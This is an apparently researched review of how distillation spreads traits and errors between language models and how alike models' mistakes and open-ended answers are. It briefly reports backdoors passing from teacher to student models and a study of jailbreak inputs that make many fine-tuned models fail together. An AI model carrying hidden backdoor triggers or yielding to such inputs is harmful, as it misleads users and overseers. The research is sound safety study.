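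In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on a shared base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proposed that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a step that brings the student closer to the teacher on number sequences also tends to move it closer on everything else. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a later finding that most of the signal lies in rare "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the transfer.

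Later studies disagree about whether teacher and student must share a base model for preferences to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals by training Qwen students on numbers from Olmo teachers and Olmo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and found no transfer in either direction. Qwen students of an Olmo teacher that preferred cats named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, but it was far weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and Olmo models,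 only 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Most of these models had just 160 million parameters, so the rates may not carry over to commercial systems.

Traits may transfer more widely through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Their own experiments suggest that number sequences sometimes carry a preference partly through how often the teacher uses each number. Random sequences that kept only those frequencies still carried 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in Olmo models.

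A preference can also pass to students under reverse KL, which had limited the transfer of the early stop in the list experiments. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text, removed passages that mentioned the animal, and used the teacher's probabilities to guide the training. The students still acquired the preference, partly because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability even where no animal appeared. In a related test with forward KL, removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it. Li and colleagues suggest that such a trait depends on choices the student makes often, whereas the early stop depended on one choice it almost never made.

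Traits more consequential than a favourite animal can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small random neural network, and students learned this arbitrary skill from the teacher's answers to general instructions. Students also acquired backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. Two models with the same backdoor would fail on the same inputs and might pass every ordinary test.

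A distilled model can copy its teacher's traits inexactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's favourite colour also raised the student's preference for similar colours, sometimes more than for the favourite itself. A trait also doesn't necessarily grow as it passes down a lineage. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits over repeated rounds of training, each starting again from the base model. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew, the model's writing got worse.

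Subliminal learning is therefore most likely between models that start from the same weights. Many open language models start from Qwen weights, so a developer may easily train one adaptation of a Qwen model on text from another adaptation of the same model. A firm that trains its own base model on a rival's answers faces a smaller risk from hidden signals, though its model can still copy mistakes that appear openly in the text.

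### Why closer imitation can stop helping

Developers usually follow the progress of distillation by how closely the student matches the teacher, which says little about errors that the teacher itself makes. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this in a simple mathematical model with two measures:

imitation error = ½ × average of (teacher − student)²

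true error = ½ × average of (truth − student)²

In Hara and Hino's model, the truth depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. They prove that making this factor stronger leaves the imitation error unchanged throughout training, while the true error rises. Two students could therefore have identical training curves and very different accuracy. Hara and Hino contrast this with earlier models, in which the teacher's errors were random noise and a student could outperform its teacher because noise averages out over many examples. A systematic gap doesn't average out, so a student is more likely to inherit a mistake that the teacher makes consistently than one it makes by chance.

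Further imitation can make a student worse. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as a phase of training in which the student moves closer to the teacher but further from the truth. The truth is hard to measure for language, so they used a third model as a stand-in. They trained the teacher on that model's answers and the student on the teacher's.

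Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. It didn't occur when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers during training. More varied prompts or a larger fixed set reduced it. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that varied data is the main safeguard. A firm that has collected a limited set of a rival's answers is at greater risk, although millions of varied exchanges would lower that risk.

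### Fewer mistakes, but more of them shared

None of this means that distillation usually adds errors. The most detailed count of inherited mistakes comes from particle physics, where every example has a known right answer. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) tested how well models could tell jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from background jets produced by other sources. The researchers trained five small student models with each of six teachers, and also without a teacher for comparison. They set every model to accept half of the real top-quark jets, then counted the background jets that each model wrongly accepted.

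In all 30 student-teacher pairings, the distilled student made fewer mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The gain was clearest with the strongest teacher, a pretrained model called ParT. A small student with the Transformer design used in language models wrongly accepted 514 background jets on its own and 335 after distillation. The mistakes it shared with the teacher rose from 211 to 235, while its other mistakes fell from 303 to 100, so shared mistakes went from 41% of its total to 70%. Given the size of the test set and the teacher's error rate, the correlation between the two models' errors on background jets rose from roughly 0.53 to 0.73.

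The high starting figure reflects common causes, since the models had learned from similar jets and some jets are hard for any model to classify. But Agarwal and colleagues also found evidence that students copied their teachers' mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Common causes alone wouldn't explain why otherwise identical students repeated the mistakes of different teachers.

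The trade-off was worse with weaker teachers. One student distilled from a version of ParT without pretraining lost 102 mistakes and gained 67 that it shared with the teacher. Distillation also made students less accurate on the tenth of top-quark jets where the strongest teacher gave the right answer the lowest probability. The teacher misclassified about half of these jets as background. Students trained without a teacher did better on them than the teacher did, and distillation made students more likely to repeat its errors.

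The large net gain may not carry over to language models. The jet-tagging students trained on the true labels as well as the teacher's predictions, so the labels could correct the teacher's errors. A chatbot trained on another model's answers has no such correction unless the developer checks the answers or adds other data. Much of what people ask a chatbot also lacks the single right answer that each jet had.

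A simple example separates the effect of removing mistakes from the effect of copying them. Suppose a teacher gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and a student working alone gets 300 wrong, with independent errors. In the first case, distillation only removes 200 of the student's mistakes on questions the teacher gets right. In the second, the student also copies 50 of the teacher's mistakes.

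| | Before distillation | 200 mistakes removed | 200 removed and 50 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's mistakes | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Mistakes shared with the teacher | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy when the two agree | 95.5% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Teacher's mistakes that the student gets right | 70 | 70 | 20 |

The correlation rises even if the student copies none of the teacher's mistakes, because distillation removes student mistakes that the teacher does not make. That increase is harmless, and agreement between the two becomes slightly better evidence. Copied mistakes make agreement less reliable than it was before distillation. The jet-tagging result with the strongest teacher is closer to the middle column, with 203 mistakes removed and 24 added.

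The student in the last column is better for someone who relies on it alone, because it gets 85% of answers right instead of 70%. Someone who uses it to check the teacher gets fewer false alarms (70 instead of 270) but misses more of the teacher's 100 mistakes (80 instead of 30).

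## How far models share errors, and how much distillation explains

In distillation experiments, researchers know which model was the teacher and look for its mistakes in the student. With most commercial models, outsiders don't know which model taught which, so researchers measure how often models make the same mistakes and then try to find out why. Most of these measurements show many more shared mistakes than chance would produce, but few distinguish distillation from other causes.

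### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

The largest count comes from Kim and colleagues, who used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, websites that rank models by test score. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
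| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some of the closest pairs had an obvious reason to agree. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which seems to be the other with vision added, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Each model missed about 22% of all the questions, and they gave different wrong answers to only about four of the roughly 3,100 that both missed. Shared web data can hardly explain this, since even the two Llama models agreed less often. One product may have been running on the other's model, or the leaderboard's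 records may contain a mix-up, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement, with the others held constant. The figures below are in percentage points, except in the first row.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
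| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| First model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| Second model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 | +5.4 |
| Extra if both are | +2.3 | +2.6 |

On Helm, accuracy affects agreement much more than a shared company does. Two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average have a predicted agreement of 73.7%, and coming from the same company adds 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared company and architecture add 14.2 points, while high accuracy adds 5.0. In a third data set, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, accuracy again had a clear effect and a shared company did not. The regressions explain between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs.

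The regression has no variable for distillation, so the small company effect does not show that common descent matters little. If one company secretly trained its model on another's answers, the pair would count as unrelated, and their shared mistakes would raise the figure in the first row of the table instead of the second. Architecture is also only a rough guide to lineage, because two developers can train separate models with the same design.

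### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with accuracy, using CAPA, their measure of similarity beyond chance. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to models in its group from other developers. The trend appeared on both test collections they used, holding in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and most of the 23 tasks of Big-Bench Hard. They compared models only across developers to keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result, but a model could still be compared with a rival's model whose answers it was trained on.

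*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a science benchmark of 1,125 questions based on tasks from real research projects. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading models at the time, tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across tasks was above 0.8.

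That is weaker evidence of shared error than it sounds. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning chemical syntheses but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. If the second task is harder for every model, their scores will rise and fall together even if they never give the same wrong answer. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of the 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, which is stronger evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that similar pretraining data and objectives caused the shared mistakes, but they did not test this.

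The closest thing to a replication on recent models is Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They gave questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and sampled five answers to each question. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They then adjusted for chance, so that 0 is the level expected from unrelated models and 1 is the maximum. They estimated the chance level from how often the other 36 models' mistakes coincided, which accounts for wrong options that models in general tend to pick.

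The average score was about 0.14, so tempting options do not explain all of the agreement. Shared difficulty might explain part of the rest, because the chance level assumes that unrelated models miss questions independently. If half the questions had a 5% error rate, the other half had a 35% error rate, and 60% of joint mistakes matched, two models with no other connection would score about 0.05.

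Tieman and Markou also looked for signs that two models would fail together. They ran both models' answers to open-ended prompts through a file-compression program, which can shorten the combined text more if the same patterns recur in both. After adjusting for how often each model uses each character, they found a score of 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. How similar the answers were in meaning made almost no difference. Distillation could produce this result by passing on a teacher's writing habits along with its mistakes, but so could two developers' use of the same instruction data.

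Other recent studies found no extra similarity between related models. Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges (models that grade other models' answers) were about as correlated when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. The errors in different models' answers had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than the rest. If common descent were the main cause of shared errors, models from the same family should share more errors than models from different families, unless nearly all the models have the same ancestors.

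### Forecasts scored against the same outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported highly correlated forecasting errors among models from three leading companies. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that were resolved between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro compared this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concluded that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

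The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two people forecast 50% for an event and it happens. Both errors are −0.5. If it doesn't happen, both are +0.5. Their errors match perfectly even if neither has any idea what the other thinks. In general,

covariance of the errors = covariance of the two forecasts − covariance of forecast 1 with the outcome − covariance of forecast 2 with the outcome + variance of the outcome

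When the forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the first three terms are zero but the last is not, so the correlation can be very high.

The table shows results for forecasters who have some skill but no shared errors, meaning that once the outcome is known, one person's forecast gives no further information about the other's. In this example, 40% of the answers are "yes" and each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around the averages shown. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

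| Average forecast when the answer is "yes" | Average forecast when it is "no" | Brier score | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18, so a correlation near 0.77 is about what this calculation gives for forecasters who share nothing but the outcome. The correlation also falls as forecasters become more accurate. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, and people that accurate would look more independent than the models even if they were not. When Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the models' Brier scores got worse and their average correlation rose slightly, to 0.78.

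Spiro took the human range from an earlier paper rather than calculating it on these questions. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions. A better measure would correlate two models' forecasts separately for the questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no". For the imaginary forecasters in the table, both correlations would be zero.

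None of this shows that the three models err independently. A wider spread of forecasts would lower the correlations in the table, so 0.77 could still include a good deal of shared error. In Spiro's results, all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a sign of shared error that the correlation doesn't measure. This might reflect a common bias, or the models might only have stayed too close to 50% on questions that mostly resolved "no".

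Estimates of quantities have a similar problem, because every model's error depends on the same true value. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* controlled for this by removing the part of the errors that rose or fell with the true value. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69, so this result is more robust than Spiro's.

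### Explanations other than distillation

Models can share errors without learning from one another, and several causes may operate at once. Each explanation calls for a different test.

| Explanation | Test that would separate it from distillation |
|---|---|
| Shared web data | Train students on the same text with different teachers, or look for errors that could not have come from the web |
| Wrong answer keys | Have experts recheck the questions that most models miss |
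| Tempting wrong options | Compare related and unrelated models on the same questions, or ask for answers without giving options |
| Shared test formats | Reorder the options and reword the instructions |
| Shared training methods | Use the same method with different teachers |
| Convergence of capable models | Compare related and unrelated pairs of equal accuracy |

Shared web data is probably not the whole explanation, because it should make models' mistakes similar by the end of pretraining. Goel and colleagues compared a few models of similar size and accuracy before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found little similarity before it. After tuning, the similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and between Falcon3 and a Mistral model from 0.02 to 0.16. Across the whole sample, similarity also rose faster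 with accuracy among tuned models than among base models.

These results point to post-training, which is also where developers often use other models' answers. But Goel and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that developers may have tuned their models on similar instruction data. CAPA also depends on how confident models are, so tuning could raise the score by making models more confident, even if they shared no new mistakes.

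A controlled training experiment could separate the errors caused by distillation from those caused by shared training text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small language models on different collections of text, some with distillation and some without. The distilled models learned from both the text and the averaged predictions of two larger models trained on the same collection. The study was about skills, but researchers could use the same design to count shared errors. They would also need to pair students with teachers trained on a different collection, because a teacher and a student trained on the same text may share errors even without distillation.

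Planted errors rule out the web as a source more directly, because a student can get an invented error only from its teacher. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the teacher made the planted error in only 2.25% of its answers. Students trained with forward KL still made it at about two thirds of the teacher's rate, while those trained with reverse KL never made it in 6,400 answers. Finding a commercial model's rare quirk in another company's model would therefore be good evidence of distillation. Not finding it would be weak evidence against distillation, because the other company might have used a method that passes on rare errors slowly.

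Wrong answer keys can make models' errors look more alike as the models become more accurate. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose that 3% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and that two models otherwise err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If each model is really wrong on 40% of the questions, they will agree on 36% of their apparent joint mistakes. If each is wrong on only 10%, they will agree on 73%, because questions with wrong keys make up a much larger share of those apparent joint mistakes. Some of the link between accuracy and shared error in Kim and colleagues' data could come from wrong keys.

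In the study of estimation, an audit flagged possible errors in the answer keys for 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error on a question by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not the main source of the correlation there. But those models were small and made many real mistakes. Faulty keys matter more on tests where models answer almost every question correctly.

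Tempting wrong options have a large effect in some fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often one that looked attractive. The study had no baseline for how attractive each option was, so the figure can't show whether the models were connected. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) counted the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models had in common and compared the count with a baseline, the number expected when each model's wrong answers were shuffled. It found that confident errors were partly shared, but this part of the study used only 46 questions, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

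The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) checked across 24 models whether a model that missed one question tended to miss certain others, as it would if those questions depended on the same missing knowledge. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it came mainly from one small Llama model. Counting a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation left a marginal effect, which Ali linked to the same Llama model and to two pairs of near-duplicate models. If common lineage produces shared errors, they should appear in near-duplicates, but Ali made the link only after seeing the results.

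Capable models might also make similar errors without learning from one another. If they have all learned whatever is easy to learn, the questions they still miss would be those on which the available evidence is misleading. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions than on the others, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

They also tested whether a different architecture makes models less alike, using a version of Falcon built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual Transformer design. They concluded that architecture probably matters less than training data and fine-tuning, but their figures leave this in doubt. After instruction tuning, the Mamba version's similarity to the Llama and Mistral models was 0.07 and 0.06, less than half the Transformer version's. Either architecture does matter, or the two Falcon models also differed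 in their training.

Distillation and convergence are especially hard to tell apart because distillation makes students more accurate. In the particle-physics experiment, students of the strongest teacher made fewer mistakes in total and shared more of them with the teacher. If the same thing happens among language models, some of the accuracy effect in Kim and colleagues' regression is due to distillation, and controlling for accuracy would hide part of distillation's effect.

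### Groups of models with the same teacher

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about groups of language models. It studies inputs designed to make models break their safety rules. Its measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together make a chosen share of a group fail, divided by the number of models in the group. If it takes three inputs to make all six models in a group fail, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. A low score means that many models fail on the same inputs.

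The researchers measured groups of models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning every model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and after further fine-tuning on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to make every model in the group fail.

| Group | Before | After R1's answers | After Claude's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
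| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The number fell at every step, although neither teacher consistently had the larger effect. After a third group of ten small models was fine-tuned on R1's answers, the number of inputs needed to make 85% of them fail dropped by 15.0%, while their individual robustness dropped by only 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models had come to share weaknesses.

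Such a gap can arise even if the models' weaknesses are independent. Suppose each input makes each model in a large group fail with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. It then takes about 5.3 inputs to make 85% of the models fail at least once. If each model's chance of resisting an input drops by 5.3%, from 70% to 66.3%, it takes about 4.6 inputs, or 13% fewer, with failures still independent. The calculation is rough, because the researchers designed each input to affect as many models as possible, but it shows that much of the 15% could come from the models becoming weaker.

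The study also has no control group fine-tuned without a shared teacher. Fine-tuning on almost any new data might weaken a model's safety training, and doing it to every model the same way might make them more alike. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers could fine-tune one group on a single teacher's answers and a matching group on several teachers' answers to the same prompts.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers addresses one of these problems. They had one image classifier label 240,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then trained 20 other classifiers on those labels. It then took substantially fewer inputs to make 85% of the group fail, although individual classifiers did not fail noticeably more often. Individual weakness therefore cannot explain the result, though training all 20 on the same new pictures might. The experiment is still better evidence of shared weaknesses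 than the language-model results are.

Both experiments used inputs designed to cause failure. Ordinary users may never encounter such inputs, and the results do not show how often models with the same teacher would give the same wrong date or misread the same contract.

### Scores for the degree of distillation

Measuring how heavily models relied on distillation would let researchers check whether heavily distilled models share more errors. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores that require only a model's answers. The first counts how often a model gives false information about its own identity, such as by naming the wrong company as its maker, when prompts try to get past its usual reply. The second uses another model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the answers resemble a reference model's in style, logic and content.

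On the identity score, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max mentioned Claude in 32% of the cases where it clearly named another model or maker as its own. On the second score, with GPT-4o as the reference, Qwen-Max got 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 got 4.10, almost as high as the 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B got 3.63. Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models are highly distilled.

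The identity score can miss distillation or falsely indicate it. Lee and colleagues note that Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT, yet Phi-4 did not get the highest score, probably because the developers had cleaned up the data about its identity. Instruction tuning can also remove the signs almost completely. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B clearly misidentified itself in 21% of tests, and the tuned version never did. A false positive can occur when a model names OpenAI as its maker because its pretraining data included chatbot answers from the web, as DeepSeek says V3's did.

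The similarity score does badly on models whose teacher is known. On a set of mathematics problems, the Llama 70B student that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 itself scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 4.43. By this measure, models from different companies were more alike than a student and its actual teacher. Even if R1 had learned from o1-preview, which DeepSeek denies, that would not explain why the student's scores for the two models were nearly the same.

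Lee and colleagues tested the score by fine-tuning a Qwen model for three rounds. On one set of prompts, the model's similarity to the reference rose from 3.55 after the first round to 4.22 after the third. But they trained and evaluated the model on the same data, so the test shows that the score rises when a model learns particular answers, not that the score can detect distillation from answers to other prompts.

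Neither score measures mistakes, and models with a similar style can make different ones. A measure of inherited error would have to compare wrong answers, and researchers would need to test it on student models with known teachers before applying it to models whose training history is undisclosed. Until then, nobody can say how much of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found is due to distillation. The evidence suggests that distillation can make errors more alike, but that models would still share many errors without it, for other reasons.

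### Where models still differ

Models can fail on the same questions without giving the same wrong answers. *CGBench* (2025) tested models on interpreting research in clinical genetics. In 74.6% of the cases on one task, no model was right, but the models' wrong answers tended to differ. This is safer than a shared wrong answer, because a doctor who consulted two of the models would often see them disagree and know to check further. The exception was reasoning models, whose predictions were very highly correlated.

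Models from different companies also have different strengths. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in biology and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in chemistry, while GPT-5 led in materials science and physics. The models' scores were least correlated in materials science. Low correlations were mostly due to a few tasks on which the models scored very differently, such as working out a crystal's structure from X-ray data.

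Such differences are useful only to someone who can tell which model to believe. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The 98.4% figure exaggerates the models' combined knowledge, because on questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

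## Whether AI makes public information more uniform

Unlike benchmark questions, most requests to chatbots have no answer key. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted 37,426 short English requests sent to GPT-4 and found that 26,070 allowed many good answers. If models answer such requests alike, the result is homogeneity rather than correlated error. This similarity makes public information more uniform only if people adopt the answers, and it reinforces itself only if developers train new models on the resulting text. Researchers have measured how similar models' answers are much more thoroughly than how much people adopt them.

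### How alike models' open-ended answers are

Jiang and colleagues gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. A separate program turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike. The average for each pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest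 shared data or AI-written training text as possible causes, but did not test this.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too low a baseline for similarity. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if they have nothing else in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found could therefore come from the shared request.

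Part of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither figure shows whether models are more alike than people, because neither team collected human answers to the same requests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

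Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 answers from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers that Jiang's team supplied from 43 other models, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% a weaver.

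Even with this correction, the answers about time show little variety, because one metaphor dominates and the many alternatives are rare. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it exaggerates how uniform metaphors are in general. Jiang and colleagues had argued that the problem called for changes to training, after one method of picking more varied tokens had little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users may be able to get the rarer answers without retraining the model.

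### Similar content in different words

An embedding score combines all the ways two texts are similar into one number. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how well this score matches human judgement by having people rate 90 pairs of answers. The embedding score correlated at 0.42 with ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences. The embedding score did not correlate significantly with ratings of similarity in form, such as length and layout.

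Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests. They expressed the results as distances, so a larger number means less similar answers, and calculated

similarity between models = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within one model)

The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn from all models and requests. A score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within the same model, which gives a score of 0.719 / 0.794, or 0.91.

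The last column of the table below shows how the distance between models changed from 2024 to 2026. It covers 15 of the 18 models, three from each of five developers of open models.

| Measure | Similarity between models | Change in distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 | −10.0% |
| Content of individual sentences | 0.80 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.70 | −39.8% |
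| Length | 0.43 | +31.5% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.34 | +1.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.33 | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 | +169.0% |

The distance between models rose on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly, although embeddings alone would suggest that models are converging. The distance between answers from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures where it changed significantly, so models became more repetitive while growing less alike. These trends describe small open models whose sizes and designs also changed over the period, so they may not hold for the largest commercial models.

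Similar content in different words may mislead someone comparing sources more than near-identical text does. A reader who sees the same sentence on two websites will suspect copying, but if two chatbots make the same point with different vocabulary, layout and closing remarks, their answers look independent.

Qiu and colleagues also followed two sets of models through post-training. The average embedding distance between models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kind of answer raters prefer. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that models' mistakes become more alike after pretraining.

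### Chatbots compared with web search

A fall in variety matters only in comparison with what people would otherwise have read. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 models with Google on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to each model, split the answers into 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, then

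effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims have an effective number of 4. If one makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the effective number is 1.8. The effective number of claims measures variety of content, not independence, so it differs from the effective number of sources.

The top 40 Google results averaged an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, which makes search 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues consider this a minimum because they counted claims from search cautiously. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied, but the correct figure is 15.7%.

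Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Giving models search results before they answered raised their average effective number from about 940 to nearly 1,600. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues think this may be because larger models memorise more.

The study did not check whether the claims were true, so a model that invents a different detail in every answer would score well for variety. Some of the extra variety in small models could be mistakes, and some of the apparent narrowness of large ones could come from repeating what is correct. The study also compared each model with the web separately, so it does not show how varied the information would be for a public that uses several models. Few people read 40 search results, and someone who reads only the first may well see less variety than someone who questions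 a chatbot at length.

The study gives clearer evidence that what the models say about a country tends to reflect English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with articles in both languages. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the other three showed no significant difference. The researchers asked their questions in English, so answers in other languages might differ.

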